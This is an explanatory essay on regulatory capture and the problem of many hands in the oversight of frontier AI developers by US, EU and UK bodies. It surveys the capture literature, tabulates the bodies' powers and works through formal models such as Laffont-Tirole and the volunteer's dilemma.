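# Regulatory capture and diffuse responsibility in the oversight of frontier AI

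## What capture and diffuse responsibility are, and who oversees frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few firms, called frontier developers, that train them. Public bodies in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have the formal task of examining, advising on or sanctioning those firms. Two problems that scholars of government described long before modern AI affect how well these bodies can work. One is regulatory capture, in which an industry turns regulation from the public interest toward its own. The other is the problem of many hands, in which so many people or bodies contribute to an outcome that nobody can fairly hold any of them responsible for it.

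Suspicion of capture is nearly as old as federal regulation in the United States. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney, soon to become attorney general, advised a railroad president against seeking the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney wrote that the commission enforcing the act satisfied the public's demand for supervision of the railroads, though that supervision was almost entirely nominal, and that the commission would increasingly adopt the railroads' views as it aged. Later scholars often cited the letter as evidence that the railroads had captured one of the first national regulators. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that the letter records one interested observer's prediction and is not direct evidence of what the commission later did.

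### A test for capture

That gap between suspicion and proof led Carpenter, a political scientist, and Moss, a professor at Harvard Business School, to propose a stricter definition. An industry captures a regulation when it deliberately and repeatedly pushes that regulation off the public interest and toward its own, whether in the text of the law or in the way officials apply it. Anyone who claims capture should therefore show:

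- a defensible account of the public interest, definite enough that evidence or argument could prove it wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- action by the industry, taken with that aim, and strong enough to explain a good part of the shift.

The public interest is the hardest of these to define. Carpenter and Moss leave open whether the repeated choices of democratic majorities or welfare economics should define it. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests reading it from statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. This works better for an agency with a long-settled mandate than for frontier AI in the United States, where the most direct candidate for such a statute, the FRONTIER Act, was still before Congress in October 2026, according to a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces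 AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Specialists also don't agree on what a statute should aim to achieve. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues collected 14 distinct goals for regulating general-purpose AI from 17 interviews with AI policy experts. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the interviews, and other goals included innovation, fairness and competitiveness. A critic who calls an AI rule captured therefore has to say which of these goals the rule undermines.

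Evidence that a company wanted a regulation, or benefited from it, does not show that the company acted to obtain it. Nearly every regulation moves money from some people to others, so almost every regulation has winners. In 1927, the US Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast spectrum. Historians long attributed this decision to the quiet influence of established broadcasters, who stood to gain from scarce frequencies. Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examined the record and found essentially no evidence of improper pressure. Every major interest group, including listeners and manufacturers, had supported the decision.

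A dispute over credit-card fees shows how a case can look like regulatory capture without meeting the test for it. In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank for charging late fees that she said broke state law. During the litigation the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the main federal supervisor of national banks, proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. Under federal law, this meant that Citibank's late fees had to comply only with the law of South Dakota, where it had based its card business. Twenty-five states and several consumer organisations backed Smiley, while fifteen states, the American Bankers Association and the OCC backed Citibank. The Supreme Court deferred to the OCC.

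Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, finds it hard to show that this episode and others like it meet the definition of capture. One could argue in good faith that sparing banks from fifty sets of fee rules would make credit cheaper, so the public interest was in dispute. The OCC might also have reached its view from the statute alone, without pressure from the banks. And the financial crisis that began in 2007 does not by itself prove that the earlier loosening of bank rules was wrong given what officials could have known at the time, since a sound policy can end badly through bad luck. Kwak does not defend those policies, but he argues that it is often more useful to ask why agencies kept siding with the industry when several views of the public interest were plausible.

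Carpenter and Moss concede that requiring proof of intent will miss some real cases of capture, but they accept this because they think false diagnoses are far more common. They think the now defunct Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled which airlines could enter the US market, comes closest to meeting the whole test, but even there they consider proof of industry intent and action elusive.

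This tradeoff is less obviously right for frontier AI. Wei and colleagues interviewed experts because most information about industry influence is not public. When the evidence of intent is in private meetings and company files, a claim that fails the test may be false or just unproven. Wei and colleagues use a looser definition, which requires an outcome against the public interest and industry influence that produced it, but not separate proof of intent.

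Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, put this in a small piece of algebra. Let B stand for the benefits of a regulation, K for its costs, C for the loss that capture inflicts, and η for the lowest net benefit at which the regulation is still worth having. Capture is strong when

B − K − C < η

and weak otherwise, so the switch from weak to strong comes at C′ = B − (η + K). Take a rule with benefits of 100, costs of 60 and η at zero. Its industry could drain away up to 40 units of value before the public would do better without the rule. Moss and Carpenter suspect that most agencies suffer at worst from weak capture, in which case repair makes more sense than repeal. The economist George Stigler and his followers had tended to draw the opposite lesson.

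### Lobbying, thin staffing and elected choices

Most contact between firms and officials falls outside the definition of capture. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation inevitable and desirable, since firms can give regulators technical knowledge and information about what is happening in the industry. Lobbying becomes capture only when it succeeds in putting private interests unjustly ahead of public ones. If a developer persuades an agency to drop a safety test that detects nothing, for example, it has lobbied successfully without harming the public.

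A shortage of staff or skill is harder to distinguish from capture, because an agency that cannot judge what a company tells it may make the same decisions as one the company controls. Moss and Carpenter draw on the political scientist Nolan McCarty, who argues that policy in very complex fields can seem to favour industry even when regulators sincerely pursue the public interest, because they need specialised information that business holds. The result may still be better than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated. The distinction matters because conflict-of-interest rules do little for an agency whose honest staff cannot assess a model, and hiring more technical staff does little if the agency's leaders have already decided to be lenient. The two problems can also overlap. If firms lobbied to keep the agency small, the shortage is itself a policy shift to be tested for capture.

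Elected leaders may also openly choose to regulate lightly. Posner (2014), in *The Concept of Regulatory Capture*, uses "capture" only for the subversion of an agency by the firms it regulates, and excludes laws that the legislature itself meant to serve those firms. Carpenter and Moss's definition covers legislatures as well as agencies, but they think deregulation through elected bodies is less likely to qualify than deregulation that an agency starts on its own, because voters can judge elected bodies' decisions in repeated elections.

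President Trump relies on "self-policing" under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 with six technology companies. In Posner's usage, this is a policy, wise or unwise, rather than capture. In Carpenter and Moss's usage, it could still count as capture if someone showed that it harmed the public interest and that the companies' own efforts had brought it about, but the companies' signatures do not show this.

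### Corrosive and entry-barrier capture

Industries may want either less regulation or more. Carpenter and Moss call it corrosive capture when organised firms weaken, delay or remove rules, including by softening enforcement without changing the text. Entry-barrier capture instead produces rules that established firms can bear but their rivals cannot.

The economist W. Kip Viscusi offered the US cotton-dust standard as an example of an entry barrier. Once the large textile firms had paid for the equipment it required, they stopped asking for changes, presumably because the same expense now deterred newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that legislative inertia or public support would explain the rule's survival equally well. As an example of corrosion, they cite federal banking agencies, which barred states in the 1990s and early 2000s from applying their own mortgage laws to federally supervised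 lenders.

Wei and colleagues observe that most commentators on AI use "regulatory capture" only for entry barriers, such as a licensing scheme that a large developer backs and small competitors could not afford. Most of the experts they interviewed worried more about rules that are too weak or absent. Some cited industry efforts to widen the open-source exemption in the EU's AI Act and to raise the amount of computing power at which a model counts as advanced. Moss and Carpenter likewise think corrosive capture, which weakens rules, is now probably considerably more common than the older kind, which creates entry barriers. Their main reason is that so much modern regulation concerns health, safety and the environment and imposes costs that firms would like to avoid.

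Posner thinks this change is a reason to retire the term, because firms that only want lighter rules are not trying to control the regulator. Moss and Carpenter keep it, and the broader usage seems better for oversight of frontier AI, because a definition limited to entry barriers would exclude the outcome that most of the experts feared. The remedies also differ, since deregulation might remove an entry barrier but would complete the weakening of regulation that corrosive capture began. If corrosive capture has left an agency doing more harm than good, replacing it may be the answer, as the US Interior Department did with the Minerals Management Service, its offshore-drilling regulator, after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

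### The channels

Firms can reach these outcomes in several ways. One is information capture, in which an agency comes to see its subject through material that the industry selects or supplies. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner, whose account Kwak summarises, described how US administrative law makes this easier, because agencies must consider every submission and interest groups can bury them in complex detail. Relying on the industry's own measurements carries a similar risk. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for instance, let the major investment banks calculate their net capital with their internal models, and received in exchange new oversight powers that it hardly used. An agency that knows a frontier model mainly through its developer's test results is in a similar position.

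In cultural capture, officials adopt the industry's outlook without being paid to. ProMarket lists Kwak's three mechanisms as group identification, status and social relationships: regulators more readily accept a position from people who seem to belong to their own group, who have high social or intellectual status, or whom they know. The economist Willem Buiter explained part of the Federal Reserve's response to the panic of 2007–2008 this way, and wrote of officials absorbing the banks' view of reality "as if by osmosis".

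This channel is hard to fit within the definition, since a regulator may come to favor an industry without anyone having planned it. Carpenter and Moss still count a change in the intellectual climate as capture only if firms deliberately worked to produce it and the public was worse off. Kwak's approach is more permissive and arguably closer to how the influence works, but it makes capture harder to distinguish from honest persuasion.

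The revolving door is the movement of staff between regulators and industry. In 2011 a member of the Federal Communications Commission left to become a vice-president at Comcast, which the commission regulates, just over a year after casting pivotal votes in a series of industry-friendly decisions. Carpenter and Moss use the episode to distinguish a plausible case of capture from a proven one. The timing is suspicious, but it does not show how she would have voted without the prospect of a job.

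Money can influence a regulator without a bribe when the regulator is funded by fees from the firms it supervises. According to Kwak, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which depended on such fees, seems to have courted banks by promising lax regulation. It let one lender, IndyMac, backdate a capital injection to look sounder than it was and avoid further restrictions from another agency.

### Many hands and accountability

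The problem of many hands can arise without industry influence. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) observed that many officials contribute in many ways to what a government does, which makes it hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Two common responses are to blame whoever is at the top (the hierarchical answer) or the whole organisation (the collective answer). Thompson argued that both distort the notion of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each person's act or omission helped cause the outcome, and whether that person acted freely and with knowledge.

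Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, shows that individuals can be held responsible for more of an organisation's failures than one might expect. Investigators who can't identify anyone who caused the environmental damage from a massive oil spill may still be able to identify who skipped the usual precautions in drilling the well. Ignorance is a weaker excuse than officials tend to hope, because some kinds of error are common enough in organisations that a competent manager should expect them and guard against them. Even so, the individual shares of fault can add up to much less than the harm. To cover the remainder, Thompson would name particular people in advance to monitor the organisation's structure and correct it, so that investigators know whom to question after the next failure. He admits the irony that this adds still more people to share the responsibility.

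Thompson wrote mainly about individuals inside organisations. With frontier AI, the difficulty also arises between organisations. Suppose a newly released model helps an intruder disable a hospital network. The developer's safety team had run its standard tests, an outside evaluator had examined the model for the two weeks its contract allowed, and a federal agency had looked at the risks it was competent to judge. Each did roughly what it had committed to do, but none was responsible for running the test that would have revealed the danger.

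Whether anyone must answer for such a gap depends on what accountability means. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) gives the definition that many scholars of public administration now use, a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A legislature that can question a company but cannot act on the answers holds it only partly to account. A developer that publishes a long safety report has explained itself, but it is not accountable in Bovens's sense unless some forum can question it about the contents.

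Responsibility and accountability can therefore fall on different bodies. One may contribute to a harm without answering to anyone, while another may have to answer for decisions it had no power to change. Thompson wants those who contribute to a harm to be accountable for it, because people who expect to answer for what they control have a reason to take care over it.

The bipartisan commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to blame individuals. One of its co-chairs later explained that a list of culprits would have broken up the commission. Its report attributed much of the failure to a lack of imagination, and described information that "was not shared" without naming the people who had kept it. Readers could not tell from the report which offices needed to be redesigned.

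### How each problem can hide the other

Regulatory capture always involves an industry pushing policy in a particular direction. Wei and colleagues note that a policy failure in which companies played no part is not capture. Capture can occur in a single agency with a well-known head. The problem of many hands concerns who must answer for a result, and it can arise even when every official is honest and no company has lobbied anyone.

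In practice, capture and diffuse responsibility are easy to mistake for each other. Diffuse responsibility hides capture because the Carpenter and Moss test requires tracing a shift in policy back to industry action. Suppose a firm wins a narrower definition from a legislature, a later deadline from an agency and a gentler benchmark from a standards body. Each concession is small, and each body can truthfully say that it did not make the resulting policy. Firms can also exploit the boundaries between agencies. Carpenter and Moss mention banks that chose their markets or legal form to fall under the least rigorous supervisor.

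An accusation of capture can, in turn, hide how many people share responsibility, because people may stop looking once they have a culprit. The Minerals Management Service became the standard example of a captured agency after Deepwater Horizon. Christopher Carrigan's study, which Moss and Carpenter summarise, agrees that special interests put pressure on the agency, but finds that pro-industry pressure also came from voters and from elected legislators, who had given the agency potentially incompatible aims. A reformer who blamed only the agency and the oil companies would overlook the legislators' role.

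Remedies for one problem may also worsen the other. Some theorists recommend splitting supervision among several agencies so that an industry has more officials to win over, but this divides responsibility among more people. If McCarty is right about complex industries, it may not reduce industry influence either, since several thinly staffed agencies could depend on company insiders more heavily than one strong agency would.

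### The oversight bodies and their powers

Oversight of frontier AI is already split in this way. The newest body is the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), a White House task force that President Trump announced on social media on 4 October 2026 (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Older bodies include the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US Commerce Department, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law across most of the economy.

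The table lists the main bodies as of December 2026. The SI Force row is based on accounts from October 2026. The other rows, except Illinois, are based on founding texts as they stood at the start of 2026, and later amendments may have changed details. Points marked "unconfirmed" still need to be checked against an official text.

| Body | Legal basis | Can it compel information? | Can it stop a release? | Who funds it? |
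|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Commerce Department decision; no statute of its own | No; it tests models by agreement with developers | No | Congress, through the budget of the National Institute of Standards and Technology |
| SI Force | Presidential announcement | No such power announced | No such power announced | No funding announced |
| FTC | Federal Trade Commission Act | Yes, through investigative demands and orders to file reports | No approval power; it can ask a court to halt an unfair or deceptive practice | Congress, partly offset by fees such as those on merger filings |
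| California: Office of Emergency Services and Attorney General | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | In part; large developers must report critical safety incidents | No approval power; the Attorney General can seek civil penalties | State budget |
| New York: Department of Financial Services and Attorney General | RAISE Act, in effect from 1 January 2027 | In part, once the act takes effect; developers must report safety incidents | No approval power | Unconfirmed |
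| Illinois state authorities | State law requiring safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| EU AI Office | EU AI Act | Yes; the European Commission can demand documents, evaluate models and fine providers | No approval power; the Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | EU budget |
| UK AI Security Institute | Part of a government department; no statute of its own | No; access depends on developers' consent | No | UK government |

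CAISI and the UK institute, the two bodies in the table whose main work is testing models, are also the two that need a developer's agreement to see an unreleased model. They therefore depend on the firms by design, whatever the attitudes of their staff. According to Crowell & Moring, the federal scheme for examining models before release, which the president ordered in June 2026, is also voluntary. The EU AI Office, by contrast, has the Commission's power to demand documents and have a model withdrawn, but it still needs people who can judge the files it obtains.

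Four officials lead the SI Force: Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff, according to CBS News. They have 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to write a report on the technology's risks and opportunities.

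Ferguson therefore chairs the FTC, which can compel a developer to answer questions, and helps lead a task force with no announced power to do so. The president has asked that task force to ensure that America "continues to lead the World" in the technology. If the FTC treats a developer leniently, an outsider may struggle to tell whether the reason is the industry's influence, the president's stated policy or the agency's own reading of the law.

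## Formal models of captured regulators and shared responsibility

Economists and legal scholars have built mathematical models of how an industry gains influence over its regulators, and of why several bodies that could each prevent a harm may all leave prevention to the others. The modeler makes assumptions about what each party knows and wants, then works out what the parties would do. The results can show which conditions make capture or inaction more likely, but finding out how often those conditions hold takes measurement.

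### Stigler's market for regulation

Stigler (1971) treated regulation as a product with a demand and a supply, whereas many economists in the 1960s assumed that governments regulate to correct market failures. The state can force people to pay taxes and obey rules, and industries want it to use that power in their favour. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, list the four products that he thought businesses try to buy: subsidies, control over who may enter a market, rules that hold back substitutes or help complementary goods, and fixed prices. Firms usually prefer entry controls to subsidies because newcomers can claim a share of a subsidy.

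Industries tend to be the buyers because a rule can concentrate its gains on a few firms and spread its costs over many people. Suppose a rule moves $50 million a year from ten million customers to five firms. Each firm gains $10 million, enough to pay for a permanent team of lobbyists. Each customer loses $5, less than the value of the time it would take to learn that the rule exists. Few customers will notice the rule, so few will vote against the politicians who passed it. The firms can offer those politicians campaign money, jobs for party members and help getting supporters to the polls.

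Stigler looked for evidence in two kinds of American state law. In the 1930s, states set looser limits on truck sizes and weights where farmers relied on trucks, and stricter limits where rail hauls were short and trucks competed with trains. States also tended to license larger occupations earlier, though Stigler called the licensing results "not robust". Carpenter later pointed out that the truck findings also fit a public-interest explanation, because thinly populated states have longer rail hauls and heavy trucks endanger fewer people there.

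The United States deregulated airlines and trucking in the late 1970s and early 1980s, which was also hard to explain with Stigler's theory because he had used both as examples of industries that benefit from regulation. A 1976 version of the theory by the economist Sam Peltzman explains such cases better. In his version, the regulator wants political support from consumers as well as firms, so it gives the industry only part of what it asks for.

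In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the law professor Dickinson applies Stigler's reasoning to AI. He expects the largest technology companies to shape any rules written specifically for their products, and recommends relying on the general law of torts, contracts and crime. His premise is plausible, but it can also support a different conclusion. If a testing rule would cost five developers $50 million a year and spare ten million people a small risk each, the developers would have the same advantage in opposing it as in seeking a favourable rule. Concentrated interests can therefore weaken regulation (corrosive capture) as easily as they can create entry barriers, and a policy of passing no new law may be what the firms lobbied for. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) likewise accepts that regulation is sometimes worse than the problem it addresses, but not that it always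 is.

### What an agency's silence is worth

Stigler made little distinction between legislators and the agencies that work for them. Laffont and Tirole modeled that relationship in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988; final version published in a journal in 1991). Their model has three parties: a monopoly firm, an agency that investigates the firm, and a Congress that sets the terms on which the firm operates.

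The firm's technology may be good or bad, and only the firm knows which. The firm can also lower its costs through effort that Congress cannot observe. A firm with good technology can therefore pass itself off as one with bad technology, by making less effort and running up the same costs. What it saves by doing so is

Φ(e) = ψ(e) − ψ(e − Δβ)

where e is the effort that Congress asks of a firm with bad technology, ψ(e) is the burden of that effort on the firm's managers, and Δβ is the cost advantage of good technology. Economists call this saving an informational rent, because the firm earns it only as long as Congress does not know the truth.

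The agency either learns the truth about the firm's technology, with proof it can show Congress, or learns nothing. It cannot forge proof, but it can hide what it found, and Congress cannot tell whether a silent agency found nothing or is withholding evidence. If the agency proves that the technology is good, the firm loses its rent, Φ(e), so it would pay up to that amount for the agency's silence.

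This payment is seldom a cash bribe. Laffont and Tirole mention the prospect of a later job, personal friendships, an industry's restraint in criticising an agency publicly, and pressure from elected officials who received campaign contributions. Such favours are usually worth less to officials than they cost the firm, because they carry legal risk, come in an inconvenient form or offend the official's sense of public service. If the firm must spend 1 + λ dollars to give officials one dollar's worth of benefit, the agency will disclose what it knows as long as

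(1 + λ)(s₁ − s₀) ≥ Φ(e)

where s₁ is the agency's income when it discloses and s₀ is its income when it reports nothing.

Suppose the official's silence is worth 100 to the firm, and a favour is worth 40% as much to the official as it costs the firm. The firm can then offer favours worth at most 40 to the official. If Congress rewards disclosure with 30, the firm can match that by spending 75 and still come out 25 ahead. If Congress offers 40, matching it would cost the firm the whole 100. The reward must therefore be at least 40.

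Congress can lower the required reward by making favours less valuable. If stricter rules on gifts and later employment cut the value of favours to 20% of their cost, a reward of 20 is enough. Laffont and Tirole caution that limits on later employment are costly where few people have the necessary managerial expertise. This difficulty seems likely to arise for frontier AI too.

Congress can also reduce the value of silence to the firm. The rent grows with the effort that Congress demands of a firm with bad technology, so Congress can demand less effort and reimburse more of the firm's actual costs. If that reduces the value of silence from 100 to 50, the necessary reward falls from 40 to 20. But a firm with bad technology then has less reason to economise. In the model, Congress does best by both rewarding disclosure and reducing the value of silence.

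In Laffont and Tirole's model, no one pays a bribe once Congress has set the terms correctly. They still count the agency's rewards and the firm's weaker incentives as costs of capture, because Congress would not need them if the agency were incorruptible. They compare actual collusion to the tip of an iceberg. The threat of improper favours can cost the public something even when an investigation finds none. The firm may also lose from its own influence, because Congress responds by reducing the firm's rent.

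If Congress can do without a firm that has bad technology, it can refuse to let such a firm operate. A firm with good technology then gains nothing by imitating one, so it has no reason to buy the agency's silence. The closest equivalent for frontier AI would be a rule that developers must show a model is safe before releasing it. Under that rule, an agency that kept quiet about a danger would not help the developer much, because silence alone would not permit a release. None of the main oversight bodies has such a power of approval, and where a model may go on sale unless someone objects, an agency's silence can be very valuable to the developer.

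Laffont and Tirole also found that a group has more influence over an agency when the group benefits from Congress's ignorance. They extend the model to include environmentalists, who want the firm to produce less because production causes pollution. Congress restricts the output of a firm with bad technology when it is unsure which technology the firm has, and allows more output once it knows. The environmentalists therefore gain if the agency hides proof of bad technology, just as the firm gains if the agency hides proof of good technology, so their pressures on the agency add up. Consumers who want high output have no such influence, because they want Congress to know the truth and the agency's only power is to conceal it.

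By the same logic, a developer that wants an agency to withhold an alarming test result is better placed to influence the agency than a safety group that wants the result published. Adding lobby groups will therefore not necessarily offset the developers' influence, because a group helps to correct for secrecy only if it gains from disclosure.

Several of the model's assumptions fit frontier AI imperfectly. The model's agency discovers the truth by itself, with a probability set by its budget. A regulator that relies on a developer's own tests may never receive the damaging evidence, in which case the developer has no need to buy its silence. The model also assumes that evidence cannot be forged. If evidence of danger is open to interpretation, an agency rewarded for each danger it reports has a reason to exaggerate. The model's Congress wants what is best for society. Laffont and Tirole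 admit that this is an oversimplification, and suggest that the "agency" could also stand for a real agency together with the congressional committee that oversees it. Under that reading, the rest of the legislature would have to provide the reward.

### Bringing in a public-interest group

An agency and a firm that deal with each other year after year can both benefit from trust, where the firm complies with the purpose of the rules and the agency does not punish every technical breach. *Tripartism* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1991) argues that the features of regulation that encourage this cooperation also encourage capture. Limiting officials' discretion, rotating staff and having one agency cover several industries are the usual remedies for capture, but they also make cooperation harder.

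Ayres and Braithwaite analyse the relationship between a regulatory agency and a firm as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by exploiting the other but both are worse off if both do so. Suppose each gets 4 when the firm complies and the agency is flexible, and 2 when the firm evades and the agency is strict. If the firm evades while the agency is flexible, the firm gets 5 and the agency gets 0. If the agency is strict while the firm complies, the agency gets 5 and the firm gets 0. In a single round, the firm does better by evading and the agency does better by being strict, whatever the other does, so both get 2.

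Now suppose that the firm partly wins the agency over, so that the agency gives weight α to the firm's payoff and 1 − α to its own. In the formulas that Ayres and Braithwaite provide, the agency's gain from cracking down on a compliant firm is

α(0 − 4) + (1 − α)(5 − 4) = 1 − 5α

and its gain from punishing an evasive firm is

α(2 − 5) + (1 − α)(2 − 0) = 2 − 5α

At α = 0.3 the first figure is negative and the second is positive, so the agency leaves compliant firms alone but still punishes evasive ones. A firm that knows this and moves first will comply, and both sides get 4 instead of 2. At α = 0.5 both figures are negative, so the agency no longer punishes evasion. The firm then evades and gets 5, and the agency gets 0.

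Ayres and Braithwaite conclude that some capture is desirable. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, which requires harm to the public interest, the milder sympathy would not count as capture. Reiss (2012) similarly argues that close relations with industry can help regulators avoid unintended consequences, and that scholars should study when closeness serves the public. One condition to look for, based on the model, is whether the agency gains less from harassing a compliant firm than from punishing an evasive one. Mild sympathy is safe in this example because those gains are 1 and 2 respectively. If they were reversed, growing sympathy would stop the agency from punishing evasion before it stopped the harassment.

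Ayres and Braithwaite propose tripartism as a way to keep the benefits of cooperation without the harmful kind of capture. A public-interest group would get all the agency's information, a seat in its negotiations with the firm, and the same right as the agency to take the firm to court. If the agency stopped punishing evasion, the group could step in.

A made-up example shows what such a group might add. Suppose, as before, that silence is worth 100 to the firm and that officials value favours at 40% of what they cost the firm, but that the group now knows the damaging fact too. If keeping the group quiet would cost the firm 50, the firm has at most 50 left to spend on favours, which officials would value at 20, so Congress can halve its reward for disclosure from 40 to 20. If the firm could buy the group's silence for 10, the necessary reward would fall only to 36. A group without access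 to the agency's information would have nothing to disclose and would not reduce the reward.

The firm may therefore try to capture the group as well. Ayres and Braithwaite's main safeguard is contestability, meaning other groups can take over the role if the first becomes too friendly with the industry. A group that stays away can still exert some pressure if it might join later. In the early 1980s the Australian Federation of Consumer Organizations had the resources to sit on only about 50 standards committees at a time. It sometimes declined a seat "for the time being" but asked for drafts and minutes. The standards body had reason to warn the federation of contentious work, since it would probably find out anyway and cause political trouble.

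Someone must also choose the group. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss two democratic ways to do this. Parties could name their preferred groups in election platforms, or citizens could receive vouchers to assign public money to groups. Contestability may be harder to achieve for frontier AI than for consumer standards, because a replacement group would need people who can assess an advanced model.

Critics doubt that these safeguards are enough. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that *Tripartism* is purely theoretical, and *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that the two underrate the subtle ways in which interest groups exert influence. The idea still attracts reformers. Rosado (2023), in *Quasi Tripartism*, describes proposals to give worker groups a say in how the US government enforces labour law. In a companion paper, *The Politics of Government Decision Making: Regulatory Institutions*,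 Laffont and Tirole considered a weaker arrangement in which advocacy groups can challenge a proposed rule at a hearing. Its value depends partly on how effective the groups are as watchdogs.

Tripartism also depends on punishments that an agency or group can realistically use. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ayres and Braithwaite point out that an agency whose only sanction is to close a business may be unable to use it except for the most extraordinary offences, and firms know this. They recommend an enforcement pyramid that starts with persuasion and rises through warning letters, fines and prosecution to the loss of a licence. Inspectors who start with friendly persuasion also get more information, which they can then use to punish someone else. In US and Australian nursing homes, inspection teams rarely left without a useful tip from a member of staff. The informants still needed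 some fear of punishment, since people have no reason to seek the favour of an agency that never punishes.

### Dividing information between regulators

Tripartism gives two bodies the same information. In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999), Laffont and the economist David Martimort examined the opposite arrangement, in which each regulator sees only part of the firm's business.

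A single regulator with all the information about a firm knows how much the firm would lose from disclosure and can ask a corresponding price for its silence. When the information is split between two regulators, neither knows what the other has found, so each is unsure how much its own silence is worth. This makes secret deals with the firm harder to reach and cheaper for legislators to deter. Splitting the information helps only if regulators might collude with the firm, since honest regulators would do at least as well with all of it in one place. It also helps less if the two regulators can bargain together.

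The same division can hide a danger from honest officials. Suppose one agency learns that a model is good at breaking into computer networks, and another learns that the developer's defences against theft are poor. Each finding might seem tolerable by itself, and neither agency has the information to realise that a thief could steal a powerful hacking tool. Laffont and Martimort's arrangement therefore works better for risks that each regulator can judge separately than for risks that appear only when someone combines the evidence.

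### When any of several bodies could act

Shared responsibility can lead to inaction even if every oversight body has all the information and no firm has influenced any of them. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described the problem in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Everyone in a group would benefit if at least one of them acted, but acting is a burden that each would prefer someone else to bear.

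Suppose n oversight bodies all know that a model is dangerous, and any one of them could stop its release. Each body gains b if at least one acts, and a body that acts loses c, which is smaller than b. The loss might come from staff time, a lawsuit or a minister's anger. The bodies decide at the same time, without knowing what the others will do.

Let q be the chance that any given body does nothing. A body that acts is sure to get b − c. A body that waits gets b unless all n − 1 others also wait, so on average it gets b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹). If every body behaves in the same way, the game settles where these two are equal, which gives

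q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

The chance that all n bodies wait is qⁿ, or

(c/b)^(n/(n−1))

If the cost of acting is a fifth of the benefit (c/b = 0.2), a single body always acts, because the benefit exceeds the cost and there is nobody else to wait for. Two bodies both fail to act 4% of the time. Five bodies all fail to act 13% of the time, and the figure approaches 20% as their number grows. Each extra body makes the others more willing to wait, and this more than offsets the extra chance that someone will act.

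The risk of capture is a reason to prefer several oversight bodies. If an industry has a 30% chance of capturing each body independently, it captures both of two bodies 9% of the time and all of five only 0.24% of the time. Similarly, Baxter argues that the many US financial regulators differ in how susceptible they are to capture, and he finds it implausible that any one group of financial interests could capture them all.

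The last column of the table combines the two calculations to give the chance that nobody acts, still with c/b = 0.2. The combined calculation is based on the assumptions that captured bodies never act and that the others know how likely capture is but not which bodies it has affected.

| Number of bodies | Nobody acts, without capture | Industry captures every body | Nobody acts, with capture possible |
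|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 4% | 9% | 9% |
| 3 | 9% | 2.7% | 9% |
| 5 | 13% | 0.24% | 13% |
| 10 | 17% | Below 0.001% | 17% |

With these numbers, two or three bodies do better than one or ten. With five bodies, a 30% risk of capture does not make inaction more likely, because honest bodies know they can rely less on the others and so act more often (47% of the time, compared with 33% if capture were impossible). The best number of bodies depends on the costs and the capture risk, so the table does not show how many regulators frontier AI should have.

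The result also depends heavily on whether the industry captures the bodies independently. Several agencies might rely on the same developer's test results, recruit from the same few companies or answer to the same president. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a common cause captures all of them at once, and that otherwise each faces an independent 30% risk. The chance that the industry captures all five then rises from 0.24% to about 10%, and adding more bodies cannot bring it below 10%. If we include the chance that every body waits, five bodies fail to act about 22% of the time and two bodies about 18%. A legislator who wants protection from capture should therefore ask whether a new body would have its own sources of information, staff and money.

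In this model, lowering c/b also reduces the risk that no body acts, without changing the number of bodies. If c/b falls from 0.2 to 0.05, five honest bodies all fail to act only 2.4% of the time, less often than two bodies do at 0.2. Legislators could lower the cost of acting by protecting officials who raise an alarm in good faith, or increase the benefit by penalising a body that knew of a danger and did nothing.

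Naming one body in advance can help even more. The game also has stable outcomes in which one particular body always acts and the rest never do, since that body knows that nobody else will. Thompson's proposal to make particular people responsible for monitoring an organisation follows the same reasoning. But if the industry captures the named body, the others may go on waiting for it. A lead agency therefore needs a backup that can see whether it has acted. A simultaneous game cannot represent this arrangement, because no player observes the others before deciding.

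### Simulations of AI regulation

Some researchers have begun to simulate AI regulation as a game played by language models. In *Do LLMs Trust AI Regulation?* (Buscemi et al., 2025), the models play users, who decide whether to trust an AI system, developers, who decide whether to follow safety rules, and regulators, who decide whether to enforce those rules properly. The paper compares the models' choices with the predictions of evolutionary game theory, in which strategies that earn more become more common over time.

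The language models showed less trust and cooperation than the theory predicted. Rewarding regulators helped produce effective regulation when users fully trusted AI systems, but cooperation could deteriorate when users' trust depended on how regulators behaved. The study is about whether regulators find it worthwhile to do their job. It does not test whether a developer could buy their silence, so it bears on capture only indirectly.

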